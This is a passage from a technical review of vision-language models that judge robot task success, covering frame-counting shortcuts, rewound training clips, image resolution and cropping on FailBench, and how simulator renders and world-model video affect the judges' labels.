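Fine-tuning lets researchers choose training clips for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on a fixed eight frames per clip so that the judge could not use a recording's length as a sign of quality. They also chose the start and end of each clip at random, which makes a frame's position less informative. If a clip runs from 20% to 90% of the original recording and the labels keep their original values, the fourth frame is labeled 0.5. If the clip covers only the first 35%, the fourth frame is labeled 0.15.

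Random windows still always move forward, so a judge could learn that later frames deserve higher scores. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues also play parts of successful recordings backward. A rewound clip might run from 10% to 60% of the recording and then back to 40%, with these labels:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4

The judge must lower its score for the last two frames. It also learns to rank the plain forward clip above the rewound one. Other rewound clips play entirely in reverse.

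But a rewound success differs from a real failure. An apple that a robot drops does not travel back along the path it came by, so the judge might learn to recognize reversed motion without learning what a drop looks like. Results for ReWiND, an earlier and much smaller judge that also trains on rewound clips, show that rewinding is not enough by itself. When Liang and colleagues trained ReWiND on Robometer's data and tested it in unfamiliar scenes, its Kendall's tau for ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts was 0.01, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

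That gap may exist mainly because ReWiND lacks a pretrained vision-language model. Training on comparisons and real failures also contributed to Robometer's result. In the same scenes, a version of Robometer trained only on progress gave successes a final score just 0.08 higher than failures, compared with 0.32 for the full version. None of these tests changes only the rewinding, so they don't show how much it contributes.

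Robometer also did well on a test that a judge counting frames would fail. Liang and colleagues used 100 real attempts, 70 of them failures. In half of the failures the robot did something irreversible, such as spilling, and in the other half it stalled or stopped too early. They flagged an attempt when its progress scores developed inconsistently over time, so they would never have flagged one whose scores rose steadily. Robometer's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward-4B, the smaller of Lee and colleagues' judges, and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

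### Scoring the change between two moments

Tan and colleagues' judge, described in the section on second cameras, compares two moments instead of viewing a whole clip, and predicts a "hop" between them. When the robot has advanced, the hop is the share of the remaining task that it completed. The prompt contains no frame numbers, so the judge has no frame positions to learn from.

The labels for these hops depend less on elapsed time. Human annotators mark the key moments of each demonstration, and every stage between two key moments counts for an equal share of progress, however long it lasts. If lifting the apple is the only key moment between the start and the end, the label at that moment is 0.5 in all six versions of the recording in the first table. Within a stage, the label still rises with time.

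Tan and colleagues also balanced the training pairs. They sorted the hops into 25 ranges by size, and within each range they included both pairs close together in time and pairs far apart. A large hop can therefore come from fast progress over a short interval or slow progress over a long one. About 5% of the examples were pairs of nearly identical moments labeled 0, to train the judge to treat no visible change as no progress.

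To get a progress curve, the software adds up the hops. If the progress so far is G and the next hop H is positive, the new value is

G + H(1 − G).

Exact hops give the same result at any spacing. Two hops of 0.5 raise progress from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and a single hop of 0.75 ends at the same place. Errors, however, have more chances to accumulate when the spacing is dense. Suppose the robot stands still at the start, but the judge outputs a hop of +1% for every pair of frames. After n hops, the reconstructed progress is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. In a recording of 1,000 frames, a spacing of 100 frames gives 10 hops and a false progress of 10%, while a spacing of 10 frames gives 100 hops and a false progress of 63%.

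This is why Tan and colleagues average the step-by-step estimate with two others, one relative to the start and one relative to the goal. If those two correctly output 0 in the example, the average x settles where

x = (x + 0.01(1 − x)) / 3,

which is about 0.5%. The correction depends on the judge being right about the start and the goal, and on a picture of the goal being available.

Tan and colleagues show progress curves for one recording at spacings of 10, 25, 50 and 100 frames. The curves largely overlap, but the plot is only an example and doesn't include a measured error for each spacing. They also measured value-order correlation on seven datasets at three frame densities: key moments only, evenly spaced frames between the key moments, and evenly spaced frames across the whole recording. VLAC, in the table below, is another fine-tuned progress judge.

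| Judge | Key moments only | Between key moments | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| VLAC-2B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Tan and colleagues' 8B judge, one view | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Tan and colleagues' 8B judge, several views | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Their own judge lost only 0.02 to 0.03 at the highest density. They say that the older methods tended to get worse as the frames became denser, but on average only GVL did, while VLAC improved. Value-order correlation is a weak test here for the reasons given above. Better evidence that the judge follows the task is its 92.8% accuracy on the 180 real attempts, most of which did not fully succeed. When Liang and colleagues tested a later version without a picture of the goal, it had a correlation of 0.80 and a Kendall's tau of 0.45 in unfamiliar scenes, so the method seems to depend considerably on that picture.

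### Predicting the time that remains

RynnValue, another fine-tuned judge, predicts the time remaining instead of the share completed. Tu and colleagues describe it as designed to suppress temporal shortcuts. The tokens that produce the estimate for one moment cannot get information from those that produce estimates for other moments, either directly or through other tokens, so the judge can't produce an estimate by continuing the trend of its earlier ones.

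Remaining time is a more stable label under some edits. In the apple example, 12 seconds originally remain after the lift. That stays the same if someone cuts the first 5 seconds or adds idle time at the start, or if the robot reaches for the apple slowly. But adding 5 seconds of idle time at the end raises the label to 17 seconds, and running everything at half speed raises it to 24. A failed attempt has no natural label, since the robot never finishes.

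### Clips that run backward or freeze

Tu and colleagues made reversed clips from their real recordings, and these clips are the most direct test of whether a judge estimates progress by counting frames. True progress falls from frame to frame in the reversed clips, while the estimates of a judge that counts frames would rise, giving a Kendall's tau of -1.

| Judge | Kendall's tau on reversed clips | Pairs of frames in the right order, if there are no ties |
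|---|---|---|
| Robometer as released | 0.32 to 0.53 | 66% to 77% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.85 to 0.89 | 93% to 95% |
| AnyviewMeter | 0.90 to 0.93 | 95% to 97% |

Even the released Robometer was clearly not just counting frames, which fits its training on rewound clips. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, and AnyviewMeter's camera geometry and joint processing of two views add little on this test. The two fine-tuned judges had also trained on reversed clips, so they could use a subtler shortcut, detecting the clip's direction from the first few frames and then counting up or down.

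That shortcut would fail on the clips that freeze or jump back, but Kendall's tau is a poor measure for the frozen ones. Suppose the last 16 frames of a 32-frame clip are identical. They form 120 of the 496 pairs, and these pairs count as neither right nor wrong because both frames show the same progress. A perfect judge and one that keeps counting through the freeze therefore both have a tau of 376/496, or about 0.76. Mean absolute error does distinguish them. If the clip freezes at a progress of 0.5 and the counting judge continues to 1, its error averages about 0.25 over the frozen frames.

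## How much do image resolution and cropping matter?

Even when the judge receives a frame of the decisive moment, the resolution may be too low to show what happened. Success at many robot tasks depends on a gap of a few millimeters, which a camera filming the whole workspace records in very few pixels.

### From millimeters to pixels and tokens

If an image 256 pixels wide spans 1 meter of table, each pixel covers about 3.9 millimeters (1,000/256). If the head of a peg stops 2 millimeters above the surface it should rest on, the gap is about half a pixel high.

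A gap that small can still darken a pixel, because a pixel averages the light from the area it covers. A black gap that fills half of a white pixel turns it gray, but a soft shadow 4 millimeters high could produce the same gray. If the gap straddles two pixels evenly, each darkens by only a quarter.

A token covers a much larger area than a pixel. With 16-pixel patches merged two by two, as Tu and colleagues describe, one token spans 12.5 centimeters of this tabletop. The peg, the hole and part of the gripper may all fall within that one token. The table compares this image with larger ones and with a crop.

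| Image | Width of table shown | 2 mm gap as recorded | Width covered by one token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at 256 pixels | 1 m | 0.5 pixels | 12.5 cm | 64 |
| Recorded at 256 pixels, enlarged to 1,024 | 1 m | 0.5 pixels | 3.1 cm | 1,024 |
| Recorded at 1,024 pixels | 1 m | 2 pixels | 3.1 cm | 1,024 |
| Quarter-width crop of the 1,024-pixel recording | 25 cm | 2 pixels | 3.1 cm | 64 |
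| The same crop, enlarged to 1,024 pixels | 25 cm | 2 pixels | 0.8 cm | 1,024 |

Enlarging the small image gives the model as many tokens as a 1,024-pixel recording. But the software computes the new pixels from their neighbors, so the gap only becomes a wider gray blur. Cropping the large recording keeps all the detail in the chosen region and uses one-sixteenth of the tokens.

A crop can only use pixels that were saved, and robotics researchers often discard most of them. Liang and colleagues stored images with a shorter side of 240 pixels, Tu and colleagues resized their real recordings to 256 by 256, and Chen prepared frames with a target of 288 pixels on the shorter side. Companies that host large models allow larger still images. Vohra and Xu (2026) found in *Know When to Zoom* that recent Claude models receive an image at full size if its longer side is at most 2,576 pixels and it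 fits in 4,784 tokens. A still of 1,280 by 720 pixels needs about 1,200 tokens.

### Enlarging pixels the model already has

Enlarging part of an image can help a model use the information already in it, even though enlargement adds none. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on questions about small objects and text in photographs. They collected 2,753 wrong answers that became right when the model also received a close-up of the relevant region.

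In their hardest setting, Ge and colleagues first showed the model a photograph shrunk to one-seventeenth of its pixels, or about a quarter of its original width. They then cut the relevant region out of the shrunken photograph and enlarged it. Adding that crop corrected 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and the test, while an enlarged crop of a random region corrected 1% to 3%. The evidence was already in the model's input, so most of these errors were misreadings. Depending on the test, 23% to 50% of the errors could be corrected only with pixels from the original photograph. That share fell to between 12% and 23% when the photograph was shrunk to a quarter of its pixels.

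These percentages cover only errors that a close-up could fix, and the experimenters supplied the correct region. When the models had to find the region themselves in the most heavily shrunken photographs, their boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions.

Enlarging the whole picture is riskier. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged images by factors of 1.5 to 6 without adding detail. On average, Qwen3-VL-8B still correctly answered 68% of the questions it had got right at the original size. The figure was 78% for Qwen3-VL-4B, Robometer's base model, and 87% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Resizing frames could therefore change a judge's labels even if the pictures look the same to a person.

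None of these three studies used robot recordings, and their questions were mostly about what a picture shows, not whether an action worked.

### FailBench and failures of contact

The best evidence on cropping for models that judge robots comes from FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues built it by screening about 30 collections of robot recordings and drawing samples from 14, of which 12 were real and 2 simulated. Each source had to show robots doing manipulation tasks, include outcome labels, and add a new robot, kind of task or kind of failure.

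Of the 2,197 attempts, 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. Most of the others were either deliberate mistakes by a human operator or successful attempts that researchers altered afterward. The team inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label was wrong or ambiguous. The main score is the average balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources, because the other one contains only failures.

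Six of the thirteen judges were general-purpose models, two had training in robotics, and five had been fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it at 0.75. The best failure detector, Guardian, scored 0.63. All five failure detectors scored below the general-purpose models they were fine-tuned from, though for two the gap was at most 0.003.

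Scores were lowest on REASSEMBLE, a collection in which people operate a robot arm to assemble and take apart components on a standard task board. The thirteen judges averaged 0.52 across 124 attempts, and none scored above 0.60. Gemma scored 0.95 on 60 real recordings from RoboFAC.

Navasardyan and colleagues read through errors by hand and noticed that models usually recognized when a robot had handled the wrong object, but more often missed failures of contact, such as a gripper closing on nothing or a grasp slipping. In one recording, the model judged a bolt inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another, the model's reasoning did not resolve whether a toy was in a drawer or just at its opening. The team did not label every attempt by type of failure, so this pattern is an impression.

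Low resolution could explain why contact is hard to judge, but so could an arm that hides the contact point or the model's lack of knowledge about how the parts should fit. A majority vote of the three best judges scored only 0.55 on the assembly recordings, so voting rarely corrected individual judges' mistakes there. Scores from people who saw the same frames would show how much of the evidence the images contain, but FailBench has none.

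Newer models may have reduced the problem. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 on FailBench's 300 attempts from ArmnetBench, a collection of tabletop tasks such as stacking, insertion and clipping. On 268 ArmnetBench attempts, Chen measured 0.93 for GPT-6 Astra with four frames and 0.95 for RoboJev with its small 288-pixel frames. However, the samples differ because FailBench used only the most successful of the seven control programs, whose failures may be harder to spot. RoboJev had also trained on other ArmnetBench recordings. Chen did not test the assembly recordings from REASSEMBLE.

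### Cropping to the decisive region

Navasardyan and colleagues tested cropping in two steps:

1. A model receives four frames from across the recording, along with the instruction, and draws one rectangle around the region that should settle whether the attempt worked. It does not know the outcome.
2. The software crops the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves those from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole. The judge then labels the attempt with its usual prompt and number of frames.

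With Gemini 3 Flash doing both jobs, the mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797.

| Source | Attempts | Full frame | Crop | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 300 | 0.693 | 0.800 | 58 | 26 |
| RoboArena | 100 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 12 | 5 |
| Robometer (real) | 120 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 11 | 5 |
| RH20T | 300 | 0.655 | 0.701 | 41 | 27 |
| UR5-Fail | 139 | 0.828 | 0.857 | 8 | 4 |
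| BotFails | 144 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 13 | 9 |
| REASSEMBLE (assembly) | 124 | 0.567 | 0.591 | 12 | 9 |
| ArmnetBench | 300 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 29 | 23 |
| RoboReward | 69 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 4 | 2 |
| RoboFAC | 60 | 0.933 | 0.950 | 2 | 1 |
| Robometer (simulated) | 300 | 0.857 | 0.837 | 25 | 31 |
| BridgeData V2 failures | 100 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL | 80 | 0.918 | 0.873 | 3 | 9 |
| REFLECT (share of failures caught) | 30 | 0.567 | 0.500 | 2 | 4 |

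Across the 13 sources with both outcomes, cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. It changed about 18% of verdicts, for a net gain of 63 correct verdicts, or 3% of the attempts. Cropping fixed roughly two-fifths of the original errors and spoiled about a tenth of the correct verdicts. Including REFLECT, 389 of 2,166 verdicts changed, which is also 18%.

An imbalance this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015), but half of the net gain comes from SimplerEnv, one of the two simulated sources. On the real sources with both outcomes, cropping corrected 140 verdicts and made 103 correct ones wrong, and the mean score rose by 2.0 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. So cropping probably helps on real footage too, but modestly. Navasardyan and colleagues found the largest gains where the camera showed a wide workspace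 and the decisive object was small.

The results for single sources are much less certain, because the judge's scores also varied without any cropping. Gemini 3 Flash's full-frame score on RH20T is 0.60 in the paper's main table but 0.655 in the cropping comparison. Across the 13 sources, the two sets of full-frame scores differ by an average of 2.4 points in either direction, while cropping changed the scores by an average of 4.0 points. The settings may account for some of the variation, since the main test used the developers' recommended settings where available rather than the most deterministic ones. The paper doesn't report a flip rate for two identical runs, so some of the 18% may be ordinary variation between runs.

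A badly placed rectangle can also cause errors by cutting out visible evidence, which even a better judge can't recover. When Gemma drew its own rectangles and then judged the crops, its score on UR5-Fail fell from 0.842 to 0.727. With Gemini's rectangles on the same recordings, it scored 0.849.

### Fewer distractions or a closer look?

Cropping an image removes the surroundings and may also change how many tokens the model uses for the important region. To separate these effects, Navasardyan and colleagues used Gemini's rectangles in three ways, with Gemma as the judge.

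| What Gemma received | Mean balanced accuracy | RH20T | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.608 |
| Full frame, black outside the rectangle | 0.784 | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| Crop at its own size | 0.787 | 0.709 | 0.634 |
| Crop enlarged to the original frame size | 0.774 | 0.742 | 0.617 |

Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, even though it leaves the size of the important region unchanged, so most of the gain seems to come from removing distractions and showing the model where to look. Enlarged crops scored lower on average than crops left at their original size, but they were the best version on RH20T.

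This appears to conflict with the large benefit Ge and colleagues found from enlargement, but in their experiments it helped most when the model had first seen a heavily shrunken image. Near the original resolution, removing the background fixed many of the errors. They also kept the full image and added the enlarged region, while Navasardyan and colleagues replaced the full image with the crop, which removes context as well as distractions.

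The ranking of the three versions is uncertain. Gemma's full-frame average is 0.751 in the main table and 0.768 here, a larger difference than any between the three versions. Its full-frame score on the assembly recordings also varied, from 0.58 in the main test to 0.608 here. With the surroundings blacked out it scored 0.652, which is only about five more correct verdicts than at 0.608. Even if 0.652 is accurate, about a third of the verdicts would be wrong.

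Sending the full frame along with the close-up avoids the loss of context. *Know When to Zoom* tested this on 601 questions about small details in large photographs. The model first named the region it needed, then received that region together with an overview. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 68.1% to 83.0%. Gains on robot recordings may well be smaller, because the photographs were often thousands of pixels wide and the close-up restored detail that the service had removed. The prompt for a robot judge in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) already combines the two, supplying an image with the target object boxed in red and a close-up of that object, followed by eight frames of the attempt. That close-up helps the judge identify the object but does not show the final contact in more detail.

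Using close-ups only when the judge is unsure could avoid some of the verdicts they spoil. Vohra and Xu gave every question an extra option for when the image lacked enough detail to tell. The Claude and Gemini models chose this option for about half of the questions they got wrong with the whole photograph but right with close-up tiles. For the rest, Claude's stated confidence was usually low, but Gemini's was always at least 70 out of 100. For Claude, adding tiles only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 percentage points of always adding them. The same rule would be less dependable for Gemini. FailBench's prompt allowed only success or failure, with no option for an unsure reply.

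### The missing test of resolution

No published experiment appears to have tested how a VLM's judgments of the same robot recordings change when only the resolution varies. *RoboTeam* (2026), which tested models that control robots, shows how software can partly compensate for low resolution. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol received images of only 128 by 80 pixels. Some wrote code that fitted the known size of a cube to its outline, and some combined images from several cameras. An outline crosses many pixels, so the pixel errors partly cancel. The gap under a peg spans far fewer pixels, and one agent noted that its images did not directly resolve the depth tolerances of its task.

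The effect of compression on robot judging also seems untested. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores fine variation within each block less precisely. In the 256-pixel image of the table, one block covers about 3 centimeters, and strong compression can erase the faint trace of a half-pixel gap. Chen resized and recompressed RoboJev's training images to add variety, but did not compare judges trained with and without this step.

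A controlled test could take sharp recordings with known outcomes, shrink each frame, and enlarge it back to its original size. The number and positions of the tokens would stay the same, so if the judge's labels changed more than they normally do between runs, the lost detail would be the cause.

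## What changes when the picture comes from a simulator?

Simulators can produce sharp images at any resolution, but even sharp renders differ from camera footage in ways that could change a judge's labels. This matters because much of the evidence about these judges comes from renders. For example, Tu and colleagues' comparison of 17 cameras and Schroeder and colleagues' test of frame density both used simulated attempts.

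### How renders differ from footage

Experiments have not isolated most of the differences in this table, so the last column is reasoning from how the images form.

| Feature | Typical render | Camera footage | Effect on judging the render |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Plain colors, few materials | Wood grain, labels, scratches | Easier to see edges, harder to recognize objects |
| Lighting | Even and constant | Glare, reflections, changing brightness | Easier |
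| Shadows | Often missing or hard-edged | Soft shadows where objects meet | Harder if success depends on contact |
| Noise | None | Grain and compression marks | Easier, especially for small details |
| Motion blur | Usually none | Streaks behind fast objects | Easier to see shapes, harder to see motion in one frame |
| Clutter | Mostly the task's own objects | Cables, tools, people | Easier |
| Objects passing through each other | Possible | Impossible | Harder |

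Shadows help show whether two objects are touching. From some angles, a cube held above a table looks like one resting on the table further back. In real footage, the resting cube's shadow begins at its base, while the held cube's shadow is separate from the cube. A renderer that leaves out shadows removes this clue.

Motion blur can obscure an object's outline, but it can also show that the object is moving fast. An apple that has fallen 20 centimeters is moving at about 2 meters per second. If the shutter stays open for 1/50 of a second, the apple travels 4 centimeters, which leaves a 12-pixel streak for a camera 1 meter away with a focal length of 300 pixels. In a render without blur, a falling apple looks as sharp as a stationary one, so the judge needs a second frame to tell them apart.

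Simulators compute contact approximately and often let objects sink slightly into each other. A gripper's fingers may appear inside a cube, or a peg may cut through the rim of its hole. Such images are rare in training data that consists mainly of photographs. The simulator's success check may also accept a state that looks impossible.

One result fits the idea that real scenes are harder to see clearly than simulated ones. *I-FailSense* (2025) tested a fine-tuned failure detector with a fixed camera alone and with both a fixed and a wrist camera. Accuracy was 0.02 higher with the fixed camera alone in simulation, but 0.03 higher with both cameras on real recordings. These differences are small, and the simulated and real tasks were not the same.

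### CLIP and the car on the hill

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that realism can matter. The study used CLIP, an older model that turns images and sentences into embeddings, to reward simulated agents for matching a sentence. One test was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. The standard picture is little more than a curved line and a small cart. The team also made a version with textures on the mountain and car.

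Let s be the embedding of the image and g the embedding of the goal text, both scaled to length 1. The basic reward, the cosine similarity described in the section on viewpoint, is then just s · g. But s also reflects things that are unrelated to the goal, such as the color of the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added a baseline text, which describes the scene without the goal. For a robot learning to kneel, the goal text was "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let b be the baseline's embedding, also scaled to length 1, and let p be the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The new reward is

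R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|².

They call this goal-baseline regularization, and α, a number from 0 to 1, sets its strength. At α = 0, the formula reduces to s · g, because |s − g|² = 2 − 2 s · g for vectors of length 1. At α = 1, only p counts. Writing p as b + λ(g − b) gives

R = 1 − ½ (1 − λ)² |g − b|².

The reward then depends only on λ, the embedding's position on the line through the baseline (λ = 0) and the goal (λ = 1). A difference between two images changes the reward only if it moves the embedding along that line.

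With the plain picture, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but its shape elsewhere guided the car poorly. It became well shaped only with both textures and regularization, and at high values of α the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill. Agents trained on the textured version reached the goal every time at most settings of α, while the team could not train a successful agent on the plain version.

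So CLIP's score can depend on the style of a picture as well as its content. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that realistic images work better because they are closer to CLIP's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because in CartPole, a pole-balancing problem with an equally plain picture, CLIP's reward peaked when the pole was upright, without any added textures. Perhaps CLIP can recognize a tilted pole from a few simple shapes but not a mountain from a line.

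The team found a similar effect with a simulated humanoid robot. More realistic colors raised its success rate at kneeling from 36% to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The new colors may also have made the robot stand out better from the background, so realism is not the only possible cause. Model size mattered at least as much. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and its success rate with the other three was 0%.

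These results may not carry over to current judges, which don't reduce a picture to one embedding as CLIP does, and some of which have trained on renders. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters chose the better of two simulated attempts. On average, they agreed with the majority of three human viewers on 82.9% of pairs from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, and on 91.9% of pairs from a simulator matched to a real robot. The control programs in the second test also differed more in skill, which makes the better attempt easier to pick, so the higher figure doesn't show that the closer match helped.

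Even fairly small models can therefore interpret renders well enough to compare attempts. These figures don't show whether the models would do better or worse with real footage of the same attempts.

### What only a simulator can offer

Simulators let researchers make images that no camera could record. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a VLM to compare images from several simulated tasks. For the three tasks from the simulator MetaWorld (opening a drawer, pushing a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), they made the robot transparent so that the model would focus on the object.

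A simulator can make the robot's arm transparent and draw what is behind it, which recovers evidence that a real camera would have lost. With real footage, software would have to remove the arm by inpainting, which means filling in its pixels with a plausible background. That background might show an empty table where a dropped ball is lying.

Removing the arm can also hide evidence the judge needs. In the earlier example of a toy monkey held above a towel, an invisible gripper would make the monkey seem to float, and the judge couldn't tell that the robot was still holding it. The three MetaWorld tasks mostly avoid this problem because success depends on where the object is. The main experiments did not compare a visible robot with a transparent one, so the size of the benefit of hiding the arm is unknown.

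Wang, Sun and colleagues obtained each preference label in two stages:

1. The model receives two images and the goal, describes each image, and compares how well they achieve the goal.
2. A second prompt contains that analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference.

The team discarded pairs labeled −1. They also tried asking for the label in a single prompt, and the resulting agents performed worse on three of four tasks.

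To check the labels, the team compared them with the preferences implied by each environment's own reward function, which a simulator can compute for any state. The labels matched those preferences more often than not on every task, and accuracy generally rose as the two images differed more in true progress. But the reward function is also flawed as a reference. For the sweeping task, it gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot does not need to do, so a sensible label that ignored the grasp could count as an error. On that task, agents trained on the model's labels outperformed those trained on preferences from the reward function.

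Comparing two renders from the same simulator also cancels out any error that the rendering adds to both, just as comparing two scores from the same camera cancels out an error they share. Scoring a render on its own or ranking it against real footage does not remove this error.

Simulators can also supply information that a camera can't. Pacaud and colleagues used controlled disturbances to create failures for training their judge. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gives its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the recorded states of the robot and objects alongside the video frames. Good scores from that set-up would be weak evidence of how well the same model judges from images alone.

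A visual judge can still be necessary when the simulator's state is known. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) uses the simulator's state to determine success on basic tasks, but uses Qwen3-VL to judge videos of long tasks, where the order of the steps also matters.

### Video from learned world models

A learned world model is a video generator that predicts what a robot's cameras would show if the robot made a given series of movements. Unlike an ordinary render, the video has no simulator behind it to track the objects, so a cup can vanish or merge with the gripper. The label depends both on whether the movements would have worked and on whether the generator showed their result correctly.

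Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, had GPT-5.4 label a humanoid robot's attempts in a kitchen simulator, using 12 frames from each of 256 clips. GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6% of the simulator's own renders. On videos that two world models generated from the same movements, it was right 64.5% and 66.4% of the time.

In a second simulated test, GPT-5.4 erred mostly by labeling successes as failures. The test had 50 successes and 50 failures, and GPT-5.4 labeled 99 of the 100 as failures when it saw video from the weaker world model. With video from the better model, it recognized 48 of the 50 failures but only 18 of the 50 successes. Some of these errors may come from the world models rather than from GPT-5.4. If the generated video shows the gripper missing a cup that it actually grasped, "failure" describes the video correctly but is the wrong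 label for the attempt.

Generated video can also make a robot look more successful than it is. *VideoVLA* (2025) describes a control model that generates both the robot's movements and a video of the expected result. For unfamiliar objects, human viewers counted 84.0% of the videos as successes, while the robot succeeded in 65.2% of its attempts. One possible reason the errors went in opposite directions is that VideoVLA's generator was given a goal, whereas Kim and colleagues gave theirs no information about the intended action or outcome.

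In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to keep their world model's mistakes from affecting the grade. The model generates two fixed views and a wrist view, and GPT-4o grades each attempt from 0 to 5 using one frame per second. A completed task gets 5. An attempt gets 1 if the video goes wrong while the robot is approaching the target object, but it can still get 3 or 4 if the video goes wrong after the robot has reached the object. They prompt GPT-4o to judge success from the fixed views and to use the wrist view only to spot errors in the generated video.

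The team used these grades to rank eight control programs, then compared the ranking with one from tests on real robots.

| Grading method | Rank correlation with real tests |
|---|---|
| Grades from 0 to 5, wrist view only for spotting video errors | 0.970 |
| Grades from 0 to 5, all views count toward success | 0.862 |
| Success or failure only | 0.922 |

The judge received the wrist view in the first two conditions, so the damage came from letting that view influence the verdict on success. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the wrist view's fast motion and close contact, which cause the generator to make more visible mistakes. But in Schroeder and colleagues' simulated kitchens, the wrist camera gave the best progress scores. A simulator renders close-ups and wide shots from the same objects, while a world model has to generate the close-up's details itself.

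The drop to 0.862 is uncertain because one or two of the eight programs could account for most of it. Moving one program three places in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.857. The correlation also measures only how well a judge ranks the programs, and a judge can rank them correctly while mislabeling many individual attempts.

### Making renders look like footage

Visual matching, a technique used in the simulator SimplerEnv, makes renders look more like camera images. It places a real background behind the simulated robot and objects, and adjusts their textures to resemble those in real images. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on three models that control robots. The robot had to answer a question, such as which of two people was smiling more, by placing a cube on one of two pictures.

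The table shows the largest change in success rate, in percentage points, across four kinds of question. The lighting columns show the effect of changing the brightness of the visually matched scene.

| Model | Visual matching | 30% more light | 30% less light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| π0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Magma | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Visual matching changed no score by more than 3 points, and for each model at least one change in lighting had a larger effect. But if each score rests on 300 episodes, as in the main test, two scores near 50% can differ by about 8 points by chance. The answers were also in the pictures that the robot had to choose between, so the background may have mattered less than in an ordinary task.

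Changes in appearance can have larger effects on control models. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that a control model succeeded 85.5% of the time on SimplerEnv's Google Robot tasks with visual matching, but 74.7% when the simulator randomly varied the scene's appearance. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that training in more faithful simulation helped control models work on real robots. Neither result shows how a judge's labels would change, since control models need more spatial precision than judges do.

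### The missing paired test

No published study appears to have given a VLM judge both real footage and simulator renders of the same attempts and counted how many labels changed. None appears to have done this with renders restyled to look real, either.

Wang, Ruan and colleagues recorded 3,525 attempts in which people operated a real robot, then replayed the same movements in a simulator with matching cameras and objects. This gave 3,445 successful replays, but the results they report for their judges come from simulated video. The replays would also need additions before they could be used to test labels. When a replay failed, the software shifted the objects slightly and tried again until it succeeded or reached a limit, so the pairs of real and simulated attempts lack failures, and the objects do not always start in exactly the same place.

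In *Agentic Real2Sim* (2026), VLM judges see the real and simulated versions of an episode together. They compare four stages of each and deduct points if, for example, the simulated robot handles the wrong object. This checks the quality of the replay, but it assumes that the judges can disregard the difference in appearance, which a paired test would need to establish.

Restyling simulated video would avoid the problem of reproducing the physics. Cosmos Transfer 2.5, a video model from Nvidia, can redraw a simulated episode as realistic video while following its geometry and motion. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) used it on recordings from simulated mobile robots and matched each new frame to an original one, so the existing labels still applied. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025), which covers an earlier version, describes changes to lighting, color, texture and fine detail. In a test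 of judges, the simulator would provide the true outcomes. The experimenter would count how many more of a judge's labels changed between the plain and restyled versions than between two identical runs.

The main risk is that restyling alters the evidence. The video model could close a two-millimeter gap under a peg or add a shadow that suggests contact. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) uses outlines from the simulator's video to keep the robot and objects in place, then has a VLM compare the result with the original. That comparison could catch a missing cup, but a gap less than a pixel high may not appear in the outlines, so a person would need to check the frames that decide the judgment. *DemoFoundry* (2026) trains its video models on matched real and simulated recordings, and measures how closely the output resembles the real video and how well robots learn from it. Neither measure would show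 whether restyling had changed a judge's labels.

Evidence from altered footage is limited and mixed. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) states that progress judges trained on large robot datasets often misjudge scenes that have the same meaning but look different. *RARM* (2026), a paper on one progress judge, describes altering a single recording of a successful attempt with glare, a green tint, a black box or a change of perspective. The judge's scores still followed a coherent path each time, but the test used only that recording, so it could not show whether the same changes would make the judge miss a failure.

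## Do results in simulation predict labeling quality on real robots?

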